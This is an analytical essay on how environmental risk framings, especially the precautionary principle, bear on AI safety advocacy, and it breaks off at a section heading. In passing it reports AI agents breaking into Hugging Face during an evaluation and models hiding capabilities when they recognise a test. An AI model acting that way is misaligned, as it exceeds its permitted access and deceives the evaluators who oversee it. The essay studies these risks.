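# How environmental movements' risk framings have helped or hindered AI safety advocacy

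## What is a risk framing, and why compare AI with the environment?

A risk framing presents a danger in a way that defines the problem, who is responsible and what the remedy is. Environmental organisations have worked on such framings for more than half a century, because pollution, species loss and climate change tend to be uncertain when action would be easiest and hard to undo later. AI safety advocates have adopted several of these framings to seek public or government support for reducing severe risks from advanced AI, including people losing control of AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction. Opponents of regulation also draw on the environmental record, arguing that alarm and precaution have drawbacks of their own.

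A widely used definition of framing comes from the political communication scholar Robert Entman. In the passage reproduced in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, he writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", and so to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A campaigner who calls the training of a new AI model a reckless experiment on the public does all four, by implying that people face a danger they never agreed to, that a company is causing it and behaving badly, and that the company should stop. A minister who calls the same training run a lead over China is concerned with a different problem and wants the company to continue, though neither speaker needs to say anything false.

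Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalence frames present the same fact in different words. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support, or that one-third oppose. Similarly, a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe and a 90% chance that it does not express the same estimate. Emphasis frames highlight different aspects of an issue, as when one politician talks about homelessness as a wrong done to children and another talks about what it costs the emergency services. Precaution, planetary limits, duties to future generations and emergency are all emphasis frames.

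This makes the experimental evidence harder to interpret. When a researcher swaps one emphasis frame for another, the audience also receives different information, so any change of opinion may come from the new facts. Some scholars therefore want to drop emphasis frames from framing research. Brugman sees reasons to keep them. Politicians and journalists rarely confine themselves to rewording, and even "equivalent" wordings convey extra information, since a speaker who mentions a policy's supporters is probably one of them. About nine in ten frames in the political communication experiments that Brugman and a colleague reviewed were emphasis frames, so most of what experiments have taught about framing concerns this looser kind.

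### Who does the framing

The environmental side includes campaign groups such as Greenpeace and Extinction Rebellion, and youth movements such as Fridays for Future, the network of school strikers that grew from Greta Thunberg's protest. It also includes scientific bodies. The largest is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments but avoids telling them which policies to adopt. Much of the campaigners' work has been to turn the IPCC's findings into demands.

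AI safety advocates are fewer than environmental advocates and have fewer resources. PauseAI, an international group, wants to halt development of the most capable models; ControlAI lobbies legislators; the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are best known for open letters. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) estimate in *AI is on the march* that less than 0.1% of global AI funding reaches civic safety initiatives. They also found that civil society is split between people working on present harms, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and people working on extinction risk.

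For most of the field's history, the second group preferred to persuade insiders. The journalist Alys Key described this "inside game" in November 2025, in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks. Their results included President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order, and by the time Key wrote, the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

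Officials can follow an argument about which capability should trigger which safeguard, but mobilising the public requires a demand that fits on a placard and still makes sense a year later. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht doubts that there is such a demand for AI. If a movement had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its demand would already have been unworkable. Leicht thinks a popular movement cannot drop such a demand and pick another, as a small expert group can.

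### From *Silent Spring* to the March Against the Machines

Histories of modern environmentalism usually begin with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), about the damage pesticides were doing to wildlife. Ten years later *The Limits to Growth*, a computer-modelling study for the Club of Rome, projected that growth in population and industry would reach the planet's limits within a century. The first World Climate Conference met in 1979. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1992 the Rio Declaration gave worldwide standing to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible damage. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases followed in 1997. In 2009 scientists proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits on measured pressures on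 the Earth system, and in 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

Mass youth protest came late in this sequence. Thunberg began protesting outside the Swedish parliament in 2018, and within months students were striking around the world. Extinction Rebellion disrupted central London in 2019. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, credits those disruptions with bringing the phrase "climate emergency" into the British Parliament.

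The AI sequence spans less than four years. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In 2025 hunger strikers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India protested against superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). In late February 2026 about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London. In March a coalition issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose endorsers range from PauseAI and ControlAI to the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

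Street protest picked up again in the autumn. According to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and hundreds joined a March Against the Machines in London on 5 December. These crowds were small compared with the millions of students who joined climate strikes, but environmentalists took more than fifty years after Carson's book to reach that scale.

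### Deliberate borrowing

Several AI safety advocates have said outright that they are copying the environmental movement, though some of the likeness might be coincidence, since anyone who warns of a distant danger reaches for similar words. In February 2023, a month before the pause letter, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel responded to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot with an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, *I am Bing, and I am evil*. Hoel asked readers to imagine somebody in 1970 who was already convinced of the danger of climate change. He argued that this person should have become an activist, even with no workable plan and excellent reasons to think nations would never coordinate. He wanted AI safety advocates to do what works for climate activists, namely "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He hated seeing protesters throw soup at a van Gogh and thought the choice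 of target was probably self-defeating, but he recommended throwing soup at OpenAI's office doors, while ruling out violence.

A few months later, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* drew nearly the opposite advice from the same history. It argues that panic is a poor strategy and that climate progress came from patient organisations, hopeful messages and trusted relationships with politicians. Its main example is the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate law of 2022. Decades of campaigning had made large-scale action politically possible, and groups that had spent years on policy design supplied many of the law's well-crafted details. Hoel is mostly describing how an issue gets onto the agenda and *Second Thoughts* how a law gets written, so both could be right, but neither essay tests its reading of the history.

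People as well as ideas have moved from environmental campaigning to AI safety. Felix de Simone, organising director at PauseAI US, began in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust industry or let it set the narrative, citing Exxon's lies about the effects of fossil fuels. *Second Thoughts* had counted the industry's attitude as a point in AI's favour, because many AI researchers admit the danger. De Simone thinks that admission misleads people into sorting companies into good and bad when all of them are in the same race. But he wants to avoid "at all costs" the split along party lines that happened in American climate politics.

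Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, is even more wary. Nguyen expects an alliance with the wider anti-AI public to bring in passionate people who understand the problem poorly, and cites the argument over how much water data centres use.

The most direct link is Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion who later co-founded Pull the Plug, the group that organised the February march with PauseAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug demands legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI, a tool familiar from climate campaigns. Mills names Extinction Rebellion as a co-organiser of the December march, but Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, credits only Pull the Plug, so Extinction Rebellion's exact role is unclear.

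It is also unclear how much that march counts as AI safety advocacy. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offers marchers a "Climate" bloc and lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage among its grievances. It does not mention loss of control or extinction. Lurken has said that present harms and unlikely but very serious scenarios need not compete. Still, the December march is better evidence that environmental organisers have taken up AI than that AI safety advocates have taken up environmental framings.

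AI safety advocates also draw on models other than the climate movement. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, looks to the British campaign against slavery, and Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, looked to Gandhi. Advocates have also copied the climate movement's language more readily than its tactics. PauseAI bars its members from breaking the law, and *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

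### Where climate and AI differ

Whether AI safety advocates should borrow from environmental movements depends on how alike the two problems are, and writers who have compared them disagree even about how many actors are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's essay from 2026, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states, which might make AI the easier problem. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, say that AI involves "more diverse actors" than climate, but give no count. They are probably counting different things. Few companies can train the most capable models, but many companies, governments and individuals use models, and anyone can download the open-weight ones. Campaigners who want limits on use therefore face a problem much closer to climate change than those who want limits on training,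 who can name the companies they need to target, although that advantage shrinks as more developers catch up.

The two cases differ more clearly in speed. *Second Thoughts* expected AI to move faster than the climate, perhaps much faster, yet in 2023 it still advised a long-term strategy because it expected disruption over the next few years to resemble challenges society already knew how to handle. After the Hugging Face break-in, that view looks optimistic. Grey and Segerie recount a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress, predicting that the best model would score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022; it scored 50.3%. Climate campaigners could spend a decade building support for a target, but for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, even the twenty years between the founding of Britain's anti-slavery committee and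 the ban on the slave trade would be too long.

The evidence also differs. Scientists can measure how far the planet has warmed, but they have no equivalent way to measure how dangerous an AI system is. Grey and Segerie collect individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which range from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Some of the spread comes from differing definitions and time frames, but much real disagreement remains.

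Hoel is not worried by such disputes. He points out that early climate worriers argued about whether feedback would turn Earth into Venus, and that the threat was real whatever the answer. The parallel is weaker than it seems, because climate campaigners could give up the Venus scenario and still argue that measured, moderate warming was bad enough to justify action. An advocate who gives up the scenario in which AI escapes human control can still point to other harms, but loses much of the argument that AI could cause extinction.

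*Notes from the other existential risk* observes that restraint is harder to argue for with AI because nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which powered industrial economies for two centuries. The sharper difference is that fossil fuels now have substitutes. Solar panels cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now, according to *Second Thoughts*, and a government that closes a coal plant today can still supply electricity. The same essay doubts that safe AI will ever outcompete unsafe AI in this way. Grey and Segerie attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for poorer countries, and AI so far lacks the first two. *Second Thoughts* calls the cost of AI safety trivial compared with the trillions that clean energy requires. That may be true of testing and oversight,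 but it leaves out the medicines and other benefits that a long pause would delay.

Environmental damage and AI risk both involve harm that people cannot undo. Extinct species do not come back, and the effects of crossing some climate thresholds unfold over thousands of years. In the worst case, AI could kill everyone, whereas *Second Thoughts* finds no plausible climate scenario that would. Grey and Segerie conclude that prevention has to come first, because humanity could not learn from such a mistake. But some of the irreversible harm from climate change has already been recorded, while for AI it is still a forecast.

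Climate change and AI have both caused visible harm. Climate campaigners can point to wildfires and floods, and AI safety campaigners to the more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database. A heatwave is a small instance of the process that climate campaigners warn about, so each one supports their larger forecast, but a deepfake or a biased hiring tool is little evidence of whether a superintelligent system would escape control. The Hugging Face break-in is more relevant, since the agents acted on their own. Even so, *Notes from the other existential risk* records that it was quickly reframed as a test with the guardrails deliberately off. The essay expects the episode to fade from public attention, as Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods did, unless a movement keeps up the pressure.

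### Three tests of "helped or hindered"

A framing can help in one sense and hinder in another, so it needs three separate tests. Does its reasoning fit AI, given the differences above? Does it persuade people to agree or to care more? Does it change what governments and companies do?

The 1.5°C limit on warming shows that a risk framing can be useful even when it is inaccurate. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that many people came to see the number as a cliff edge, although the science never supported this and researchers had described many thresholds at different temperatures. The framing still focused attention and gave campaigners a target to hold governments to. But when 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain quickly why all was not lost.

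Public opinion and policy also don't always move together. Polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited by Transformer, found that 72% of the British public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Yet Britain still had very little AI regulation at the time of the London march in February 2026. The protest group Insulate Britain is an example of the reverse. Its road blockades were unpopular, and the group itself declared that they had failed, but Social Change Lab credits them with raising the profile of home insulation enough that more moderate groups could win policy changes. The Lab specializes in studying protest and is sympathetic to it, and its claim can't be checked against what would have happened without the blockades.

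## Does the reasoning of the precautionary principle fit AI?

Governments and activists have written many versions of the precautionary principle, some far more demanding than others, though campaigners often speak of it as one rule. Whether its reasoning fits AI depends on the version.

### Two wordings

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but a government can still delay because the measures are too expensive or because it lacks the means. The principle covers only "cost-effective" measures and asks states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities".

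In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, and wrote a much stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). When an activity poses any threat of harm to human health or the environment, the statement calls for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and it sets no limit on their cost. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to whoever wants to carry out the activity.

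The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes how the philosopher Daniel Steel breaks every such rule into the same parts. A harm condition sets how bad the threat must be, a knowledge condition sets how much evidence for it is needed, and the rule prescribes a response if the threat meets both. The last row of the table puts a typical demand for a halt to superintelligence into the same form.

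| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Anything short of full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects still unproven | Take precautions; the proponent must show safety |
| A halt to superintelligence | Human extinction | A credible scientific argument | Prohibit development until the developer shows safety |

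The stricter the precaution, the more severe the harm or the stronger the evidence must be. An advocate who wants to ban a technology on thin evidence must show that the threatened harm would be terrible, but a smaller harm or weaker evidence can be enough to justify requiring companies to test their products.

### What the weak version adds

Philosophers call the Rio wording weak because it only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this requirement is trivial, since everyone already meets it. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, also finds it hard to see the wording as more than a truism.

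The environmental record suggests otherwise. Regulators disregarded early warnings about asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the damage. Steel also argues that even the weak version limits how officials may make decisions. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so officials who insist on it where no reliable numbers exist will do nothing, which the principle forbids. Expert estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that a regulator who waited for an agreed figure would wait indefinitely.

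In 2023 a *Nature* editorial broke the weak rule by urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present risks. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one can kill the patient. Criminal courts, by contrast, accept letting some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. In both cases the burden of proof is heavier for the side whose mistakes would do more damage. Price argues that in the AI debate, the heavier burden falls on those who want to set the risk aside.

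Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude yardstick. Airlines have about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats this rate as the most risk anyone should accept from a technology that might cause human extinction. Price takes no position on whether AI is that dangerous, but objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out as confidently as their tone implied.

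I find nothing wrong with this as an argument about attention, but it does not get anyone to a policy.

A government could take the risk entirely seriously and respond by funding research. The low threshold also covers every catastrophe anyone can describe, which is why the knowledge condition matters.

The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle requires a plausible threat, one supported by scientific arguments such as precedents, analogies or a good fit with what researchers already know. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts that AI qualifies, because experts disagree so strongly about it. But the principle is meant for cases where experts disagree, so the test is whether somebody can describe a credible route to the harm.

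In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes how engineers could build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world, perhaps soon. Unless engineers align those machines' goals with human values, the machines may put other goals first. Häggström cites laboratory findings of models misbehaving despite their developers' efforts, and the Hugging Face break-in has since added a case from outside the laboratory. Together, these points make the threat more than a bare possibility, which is enough for a weak version of the precautionary principle, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

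### Who has to prove what

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, developers must show that their product is safe. Defenders usually mean proof up to a threshold that regulators set in advance, though critics often take this to mean absolute proof, which nobody could supply. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company that needs evidence of safety has a reason to collect it, whereas a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may prefer not to look. Putting the burden of proof on developers suits AI well because they have the best access to their own models.

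Häggström wants developers to demonstrate before release that the risk is small, but explains why they can't at present. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. Testers are also exposed to the model before they know whether it is dangerous, which is a problem if it can manipulate people.

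Chemical regulators typically take the dose that proved acceptable in animals and divide it by 100 to allow for what they don't know. AI regulators have no equivalent dose to divide. If Häggström is right about testing, any demanding standard of proof would amount to a ban on the most capable models, at least until somebody invents better tests. Some advocates want such a ban, but they should argue for it openly, because "the developer must show safety" sounds like a much milder request.

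Arcuri suggests sharing the burden of proof. People who want regulation would present some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and developers would have to supply specified information to get approval. AI developers could meet this standard more easily than the Wingspread statement's, but it would also allow models that nobody has shown to be safe.

### When to plan for the worst

Philosophers have tried to give precaution a firmer basis in maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a cautious option yields either 7 or 6, and a bold one yields either 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the cautious option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. That choice seems timid, and it would be absurd if the bold option had a 99% chance of yielding 15.

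In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

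Gardiner regards climate change as a standard case. Scientists cannot say exactly what level of emissions would trigger an extreme catastrophe, so the condition about probabilities holds. AI meets that condition even more clearly. However, advocates weaken this part of their case when they quote high probabilities. Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%. Anyone who trusts such numbers does not need maximin, because an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits is enough to reject a 10% chance of killing everyone. Advocates can still cite these estimates as a sign that informed people find the threat realistic, without relying on any one figure.

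The threat of extinction also makes the rejected option unacceptable, but the cautious option must guarantee an acceptable outcome, which is hard to establish. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, make this objection to Henry Shue, a philosopher who applied Rawls's reasoning to the choice between ambitious and unambitious emissions cuts. They argue that no single person or body makes that choice, that nobody knows in enough detail how a fully decarbonised energy system would work, and that the measures needed for ambitious cuts may carry catastrophic risks of their own. A government that moves too fast may also lose office to one that does nothing.

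A halt to AI training is simpler to describe than a new energy system, but both depend on what many companies and countries do. If one company or country stops training and the others continue, extinction remains possible. Stopping alone and continuing then have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Maximin does support a halt that everyone observes, but a single company or government can only decide whether to stop its own training.

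### The benefits of AI

Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Shue's *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* argues for immediate climate action where massive losses are possible, their likelihood passes a threshold and the cost of prevention is not excessive. Steigleder and colleagues dispute the claim about cost. Even if they are right, fossil fuels have substitutes, while a country that forgoes advanced AI may have no other source of the same medicines or discoveries. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein counts a product among the most difficult cases for precaution when it has significant benefits and a catastrophic worst case with no usable probability.

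The economist Jonathan Aldred offers one way out by treating some outcomes as so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Few people apply this consistently. Häggström notes that even crossing a street carries a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and people cross anyway. Stefánsson thinks that refusing ever to trade catastrophic risk against ordinary goods is too implausible to deserve serious discussion.

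A more promising reply is that the gains at stake are smaller than they seem. A halt to superintelligence need not take away tools that already help with vaccines or model how proteins fold, so we would lose only what more powerful systems would add. If researchers eventually learn to build such systems safely, much of that loss would be delay. Still, people who die during the delay would lose everything they might have gained from those systems, so they have good reason to care about gains above the minimum.

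In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own was 2%, because much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. If so, a world without advanced AI isn't a safe minimum.

So the condition holds for people who are content with the present world and think it reasonably secure, but fails for people who are desperately ill or expect some other disaster. The disagreement is partly about what people want, so further research on AI would not settle it. That raises the question of who is entitled to decide.

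### Risking other people's lives

Häggström asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline the offer. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding in 2025 whether to release the GPT-5 model.

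Häggström's comparison of GPT-5 to a driver who risks four lives to save five minutes is unfair in one respect, since five minutes is a trivial gain. He concedes that GPT-5 might do vastly more good than that, but answers that the possible loss also grows, from four lives to eight billion. The part of the example that still holds despite this objection is that the driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Altman asked almost none of the people whose lives might be at stake.

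Medical ethics requires informed consent in such cases, but that rule is hard to extend to a whole population. No large project could go ahead if every person had a veto, but letting a majority decide imposes the risk on some people who refused it. Philosophers have faced the same problem with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Häggström settles for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and notes that no country has held such an election.

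In a related argument from climate ethics, Simon Caney holds that affluent people who continue to pollute are gambling with the basic rights of the poor while receiving almost all the benefits themselves. This fits AI less well, because a cure for cancer would help patients as well as the shareholders of the company that found it. Refusing to build AI would also deny its possible benefits to people who never agreed to give them up, including patients who would gladly take the risk.

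Consent therefore supports a demand for a public decision more directly than a demand for a pause. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries want to slow the race to superintelligence, so a vote might produce a pause. But anyone who argues from consent has to accept the result if voters choose to go ahead, as Pull the Plug would have to with its binding citizens' assemblies.

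### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection, made in *Precautions & nature*, is that strong versions of the principle are incoherent. If people must avoid every step that might cause harm, they must avoid regulation too, because regulation can also cause harm. Banning an AI system might delay a vaccine, and allowing it might lead to a disaster, so the principle rules out both. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a related political complaint, that precaution held back nuclear power.

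Sunstein criticizes a rule that any possible risk can trigger, like the Wingspread wording read literally. Gardiner's conditions avoid this problem by requiring that one option risk an unacceptable outcome and the other offer an acceptable minimum. Sunstein has also proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. LSE's *Risky Business* describes a similar proposal by Read and colleagues, who would let precaution decide only where the harm could spread through a whole system and cause irreversible ruin, such as extinction.

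Steel addresses the objection by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not advise both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test. To build a usable version, Steel first picks a safety target and treats failure to meet it as the harm, then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

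For AI, the principle's recommendation depends on the harm and the standard of evidence it specifies. Suppose the harm is a million deaths. Continued development might cause that many, but so might a long delay in medical research, so the principle would condemn both, as Sunstein predicts. If the harm is extinction but any conceivable story counts as evidence, the principle still condemns both, because somebody can imagine a pandemic that only advanced AI could have stopped. If the evidence must be a credible scientific account of how extinction would happen, loss of control over AI arguably qualifies, while extinction caused by a pause has much less support. The principle can then recommend a pause without contradicting itself.

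Consistency thus favors a narrow principle about extinction, which gives AI safety advocates little to offer allies who worry about biased algorithms or lost jobs. If testing and oversight could meet the same safety target as a ban with fewer drawbacks, efficiency would count against the ban, and Steel's rule would require those measures instead. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether Häggström is right that current tests don't work.

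Steel also uses history to answer fears of excessive precaution. He reviewed supposed examples and found that governments had often imposed no regulation at all, and that the rules they did impose were mostly limited and easy to reverse. One alleged excess was a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. That record offers some comfort about modest rules for AI, but not about a worldwide halt, which would be far more drastic.

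### One release at a time

Even if the precautionary principle is consistent, someone must decide what to apply it to. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that the risks precaution is meant to prevent usually build up over many choices, none of which looks dangerous by itself. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies this problem to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

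Suppose a regulator blocks any model release with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Companies then release 100 models, each of which adds an independent 0.1% chance, and every release passes. The chance that none causes a catastrophe is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. A regulator who applied the 1% limit to the whole group would have blocked it, and one who kept a running total would have blocked the eleventh release, which raises the total from just under 1% to about 1.1%.

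Häggström gives the same warning about the Faust parameter. If Altman accepted a 2% risk of extinction for GPT-5, the same reasoning would allow 2% for GPT-6 and for each rival's models. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

These sums assume that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't. If all the models share one flaw that has a 0.1% chance of being fatal, releasing 100 of them adds almost nothing to the risk of releasing one. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release may rise. The exact total matters less than the fact that no one calculates it under a release-by-release rule.

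Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle can even require a release when a decision-maker considers that release in isolation, because the added risk is tiny and the benefit is significant. The same person would probably choose caution when considering the whole series of releases. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge releases individually or together, and given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh expects them to judge each one individually.

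Stefánsson proves that this is hard to repair. If a rule lets people overlook small differences in catastrophic risk, their preferences can become circular. They may prefer each new model to the one before, because it is more useful and barely more dangerous, yet prefer the first model to the last, because the last is much more dangerous. If the rule instead tolerates all catastrophic risk below some threshold, they can avoid this circularity, but they can no longer judge products separately. They would have to evaluate together every product and policy they will ever consider, which nobody can do.

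The problem is worse for some AI risks than for others. Vredenburgh draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, in which an abrupt event causes extinction or permanent decline, and accumulative risks, in which AI gradually weakens connected systems until some shock brings them down. Nuclear war is Vredenburgh's example of a decisive risk, and a financial crisis illustrates an accumulative one. For years before the 2008 crash, banks ran down their reserves, but while they could borrow from one another, no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules.

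For decisive risk, a regulator can at least ask whether a particular model could cause a disaster. For accumulative risk, a regulator who asks only that will miss the danger, because the harm comes from many ordinary systems in many institutions. Waiting for a warning accident may not help either, since the institutions as a whole can seem robust until shortly before they fail. Vredenburgh suggests borrowing the stress tests that central banks now use, though researchers don't yet have good ways to measure how vulnerable a society is to AI.

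### What climate policy does about scope

Climate change has the same problem, since no single flight or power station makes a noticeable difference to the temperature. Emissions budgets are the standard answer. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so scientists can estimate how much more people can emit without exceeding a temperature limit, and governments can count each tonne against that amount. The budget fixes the scope in advance, and nobody can escape it by pointing out that their own share is small.

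*Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency* gives a theoretical reason for setting such limits early. It models a decision-maker whose actions add up over time and who cannot tell whether those actions have already passed a tipping point. A decision-maker who chooses afresh at each moment may increase the activity too quickly. A precautionary restriction imposed at the start can prevent this, and is the best policy when the tipping point is unlikely to be crossed early.

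A carbon budget still has to be enforced, and emissions have risen substantially since the Rio conference. But a budget does solve the logical problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on warming whoever emits it. Carbon dioxide also stays in the atmosphere, so past emissions still count.

AI releases lack both features. The nearest equivalent to a carbon budget would be a cap on the total probability of catastrophe, but nobody can measure how much of it a given model uses up. Past risks are also easier to dismiss, because after 50 releases without a catastrophe, a company can argue that those dangers have passed and only the next release's 0.1% risk counts. That argument is partly wrong, since people keep using old models and nobody can recall open-weight ones. But without an agreed unit for the remaining danger, a regulator would struggle to show how much of the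 budget is gone.

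## Has precaution worked as a political demand on AI?

Environmentalists got precaution into binding law without solving these logical problems. Their clearest successes were on ozone, genetically modified crops and industrial chemicals, where governments could restrict a product without giving up much that people wanted. AI safety advocates have asked for similar treatment of the most powerful AI systems since 2023, but no government has made developers prove they can control such a system before building it.

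### Ozone, crops and chemicals

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while researchers were still confirming the hole's cause, and the negotiators wrote "precautionary measures" into its preamble.

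Industrialised countries at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only in 1990, when the evidence was stronger. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and the largest, DuPont, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and stood to profit from selling replacements. Wealthy countries also paid poorer ones to switch.

Some substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them by guaranteeing a market. AI safety advocates could argue more often that a firm limit on uncontrollable systems might likewise push companies to spend money on controllable ones. But chemists in 1987 knew that a replacement had to cool a refrigerator without releasing chlorine, while AI researchers have no comparable specification for a safe superintelligence.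 Some of the CFC replacements also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

The European Union went further with genetically modified crops. Since 1990, companies have needed a risk assessment and official approval before releasing one. Between 1998 and 2004 European governments approved none, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. EU farmers grow only one modified crop on any scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

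Europeans could reject genetically modified crops without giving up much. Farmers had conventional seed, shoppers saw little benefit in modified food, and the mad cow disease scandal had left them distrustful of official assurances about food safety. Livestock farmers kept importing modified soya as feed, so Europe still got some of the benefits of a technology it barely allowed in its own fields.

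Campaigners won all this without showing that the crops were harmful. The economist Quiggin describes how biologists took precautions early, after the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, and how later research established fairly convincingly that modified food was as safe as food from ordinary breeding. Quiggin thinks precaution worked well here, because scientists tested the nightmare scenarios and could mostly set them aside. But political resistance in the EU continued despite the evidence, so AI developers who are asked to prove their systems safe first have some reason to wonder whether any proof would be enough.

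The EU's chemicals law, REACH, is a better model for AI. Since 2007, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance each year have had to register safety data in order to sell it, a rule officials call "no data, no market". Only the most dangerous substances need specific permission, and applicants must analyse whether safer alternatives exist. Most companies have to supply evidence but don't have to convince regulators that a substance is safe before selling it, which is close to the shared burden of proof that Arcuri proposes.

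### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

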